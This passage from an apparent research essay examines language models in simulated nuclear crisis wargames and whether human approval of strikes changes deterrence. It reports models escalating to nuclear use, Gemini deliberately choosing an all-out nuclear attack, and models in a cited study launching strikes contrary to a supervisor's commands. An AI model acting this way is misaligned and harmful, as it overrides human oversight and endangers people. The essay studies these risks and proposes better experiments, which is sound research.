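| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits the conclusion, but the other two do not. The GPT-5.2 players trusted each other's announcements as much as the Claude players did, yet never went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns. The Gemini players, who trusted each other least, made a nuclear move first. The table shows that two players can believe each other and still escalate, but it cannot show that belief caused the escalation, because each pair played only one game and the Claude and GPT-5.2 games used different crises.

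The rules of the game may explain more than the ratings do. In the retaliation game, a believed threat restrains the challenger because holding back avoids the punishment. In Payne's game, a model that expected its opponent to escalate would lose territory by holding back, so believing the threat gave it a reason to escalate further. The threats were only weakly conditional on what the model did, and greater credibility could not make up for that.

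This may also be why nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level moves and after 27 percent of 285 explicit conditional threats. Payne does not report how often they de-escalated without being threatened, so even these successes may not be due to the threats. No model ever chose one of the eight actions that gave ground, but their instructions had discouraged it. In one crisis the models were told that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another that the side that struck first would probably survive.

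### What a person might have stopped

Three moves in the tournament reached the top of the scale, an all-out nuclear attack. Gemini chose one deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told to expect a first strike. The other two came from GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, but simulated accidents turned both into all-out nuclear attacks.

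A person who recognized accidents and could cancel them would have prevented the last step in both GPT-5.2 games, although tactical nuclear strikes would still have gone ahead in one of them. Stopping Gemini would have required someone to overrule a decision that the model had reasoned through and explained. The models' explanations could be reassuring. GPT-5.2 described its tactical strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", and an officer with a minute to review the order might well have found that acceptable.

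GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale that runs to 1,000, where 450 is the first battlefield use of a nuclear weapon, its median highest action was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. It won six of its eight deadline games, partly because opponents had learned to expect restraint. An officer who had spent months watching such a system behave cautiously would also have learned to expect restraint, and might approve its orders with the least thought just when it had become most dangerous. Payne admits that the deadline games also used different crises from the open-ended ones, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the change.

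GPT-5.2's restraint also weakens an assumption behind automated threats. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that computers do not take into account whether a launch is ruinous unless someone has programmed them to. Language models, however, pick up preferences in training, and Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate. A state that handed its threats to such a model might find that the model, like some human officers, was reluctant to carry them out. Its rival would have to guess how the model would behave under pressure, as it would with a person.

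The tournament can't show how much difference a person would make, because every game left people out. Testing that would require games in which a person had to approve nuclear moves and the opposing model was told so. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models, which all the companies have since released, may behave differently. Every game was also in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) raises this limitation and asks whether prompting a model in another language, with different associations in its training data, could make it more restrained.

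### Other simulated crises

Models other than Payne's have also escalated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models each ran eight nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions. Every model escalated at first, whether the simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular event. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback. That fits Payne's guess about GPT-5.2, though one model is weak evidence.

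*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports a study of 12 more recent models, which sometimes launched nuclear strikes in simulations contrary to a supervisor's commands. The supervisor's apparent veto was only an instruction, and the models still had the means to launch. A real veto would have to be a physical or software lock that the model cannot open, like Kimball's proposed firebreaks. A rival that had read these results would have good reason to ask which kind of veto a state had before being reassured by it.

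Most experiments with people have not varied human approval. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players run by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts could choose whether an AI-enabled weapon would fire automatically or only pick out targets. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training, so the game shows when people give up a veto but not how an opponent reacts. According to Payne, the language models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

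In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran crisis games as a randomized trial. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the games varied what they knew about how far a rival power had integrated AI into its security system. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on strategy. The finding is in tension with the British surveys, but "AI integration" is vague and could mean better logistics, whereas Putin's announcement in the Estonia scenario concerned the launch of a nuclear weapon at Britain, which is much harder to ignore.

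Another wargame, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, suggests that weaknesses in a command system can encourage an opponent to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. An automated launcher would be an obvious target for such a hack, which gives a state another reason to keep it secret, as Moscow did with Perimeter.

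### The missing comparison

As of late 2026, no wargame or survey published in the past two years appears to vary only whether a person must approve a strike. The British surveys come nearest, but they compare a machine with a leader who controls everything, and leave out the arrangements armed forces use, with a person in or on the loop. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) recommended more wargames and more work on how AI affects deterrence.

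*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a market experiment with a cleaner comparison. Some participants could hand their pricing entirely to an algorithm, while others could take its recommendation and then override it. The algorithm helps sellers keep prices high, since anyone who deviates from its price earns less. The researchers expected people to use the algorithm more often if they could override it, but thought that overriding might bring prices back down. A veto would then make delegation more attractive but weaken the commitment, the same trade-off a government faces with an automated threat.

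Some evidence supports the first half of that prediction. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiation among several parties, people preferred AI help that they could override, even though the AI was better at the task. If leaders feel the same way, most automated weapons will still let a person intervene, and rivals will seldom need to ask whether a veto exists.

In a crisis version of the pricing experiment, researchers could tell respondents that a machine launches on its own, that it launches unless an officer objects, or that it launches only if an officer approves, while keeping the rest of the scenario the same. To measure conditionality, they would have to ask how likely a strike is if the adversary crosses the line and how likely it is if the adversary does not.

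The difference between an officer who can object and one who must approve is probably smaller than the 12.3-point difference between a computer and Putin. If estimates typically vary by about 30 points from person to person, reliably detecting a 6-point difference takes about 390 people in each group, and detecting a 3-point difference takes nearly 1,600. Researchers can recruit that many citizens, but the House of Commons has only 650 members, so a survey of politicians would again have to show each of them more than one version.
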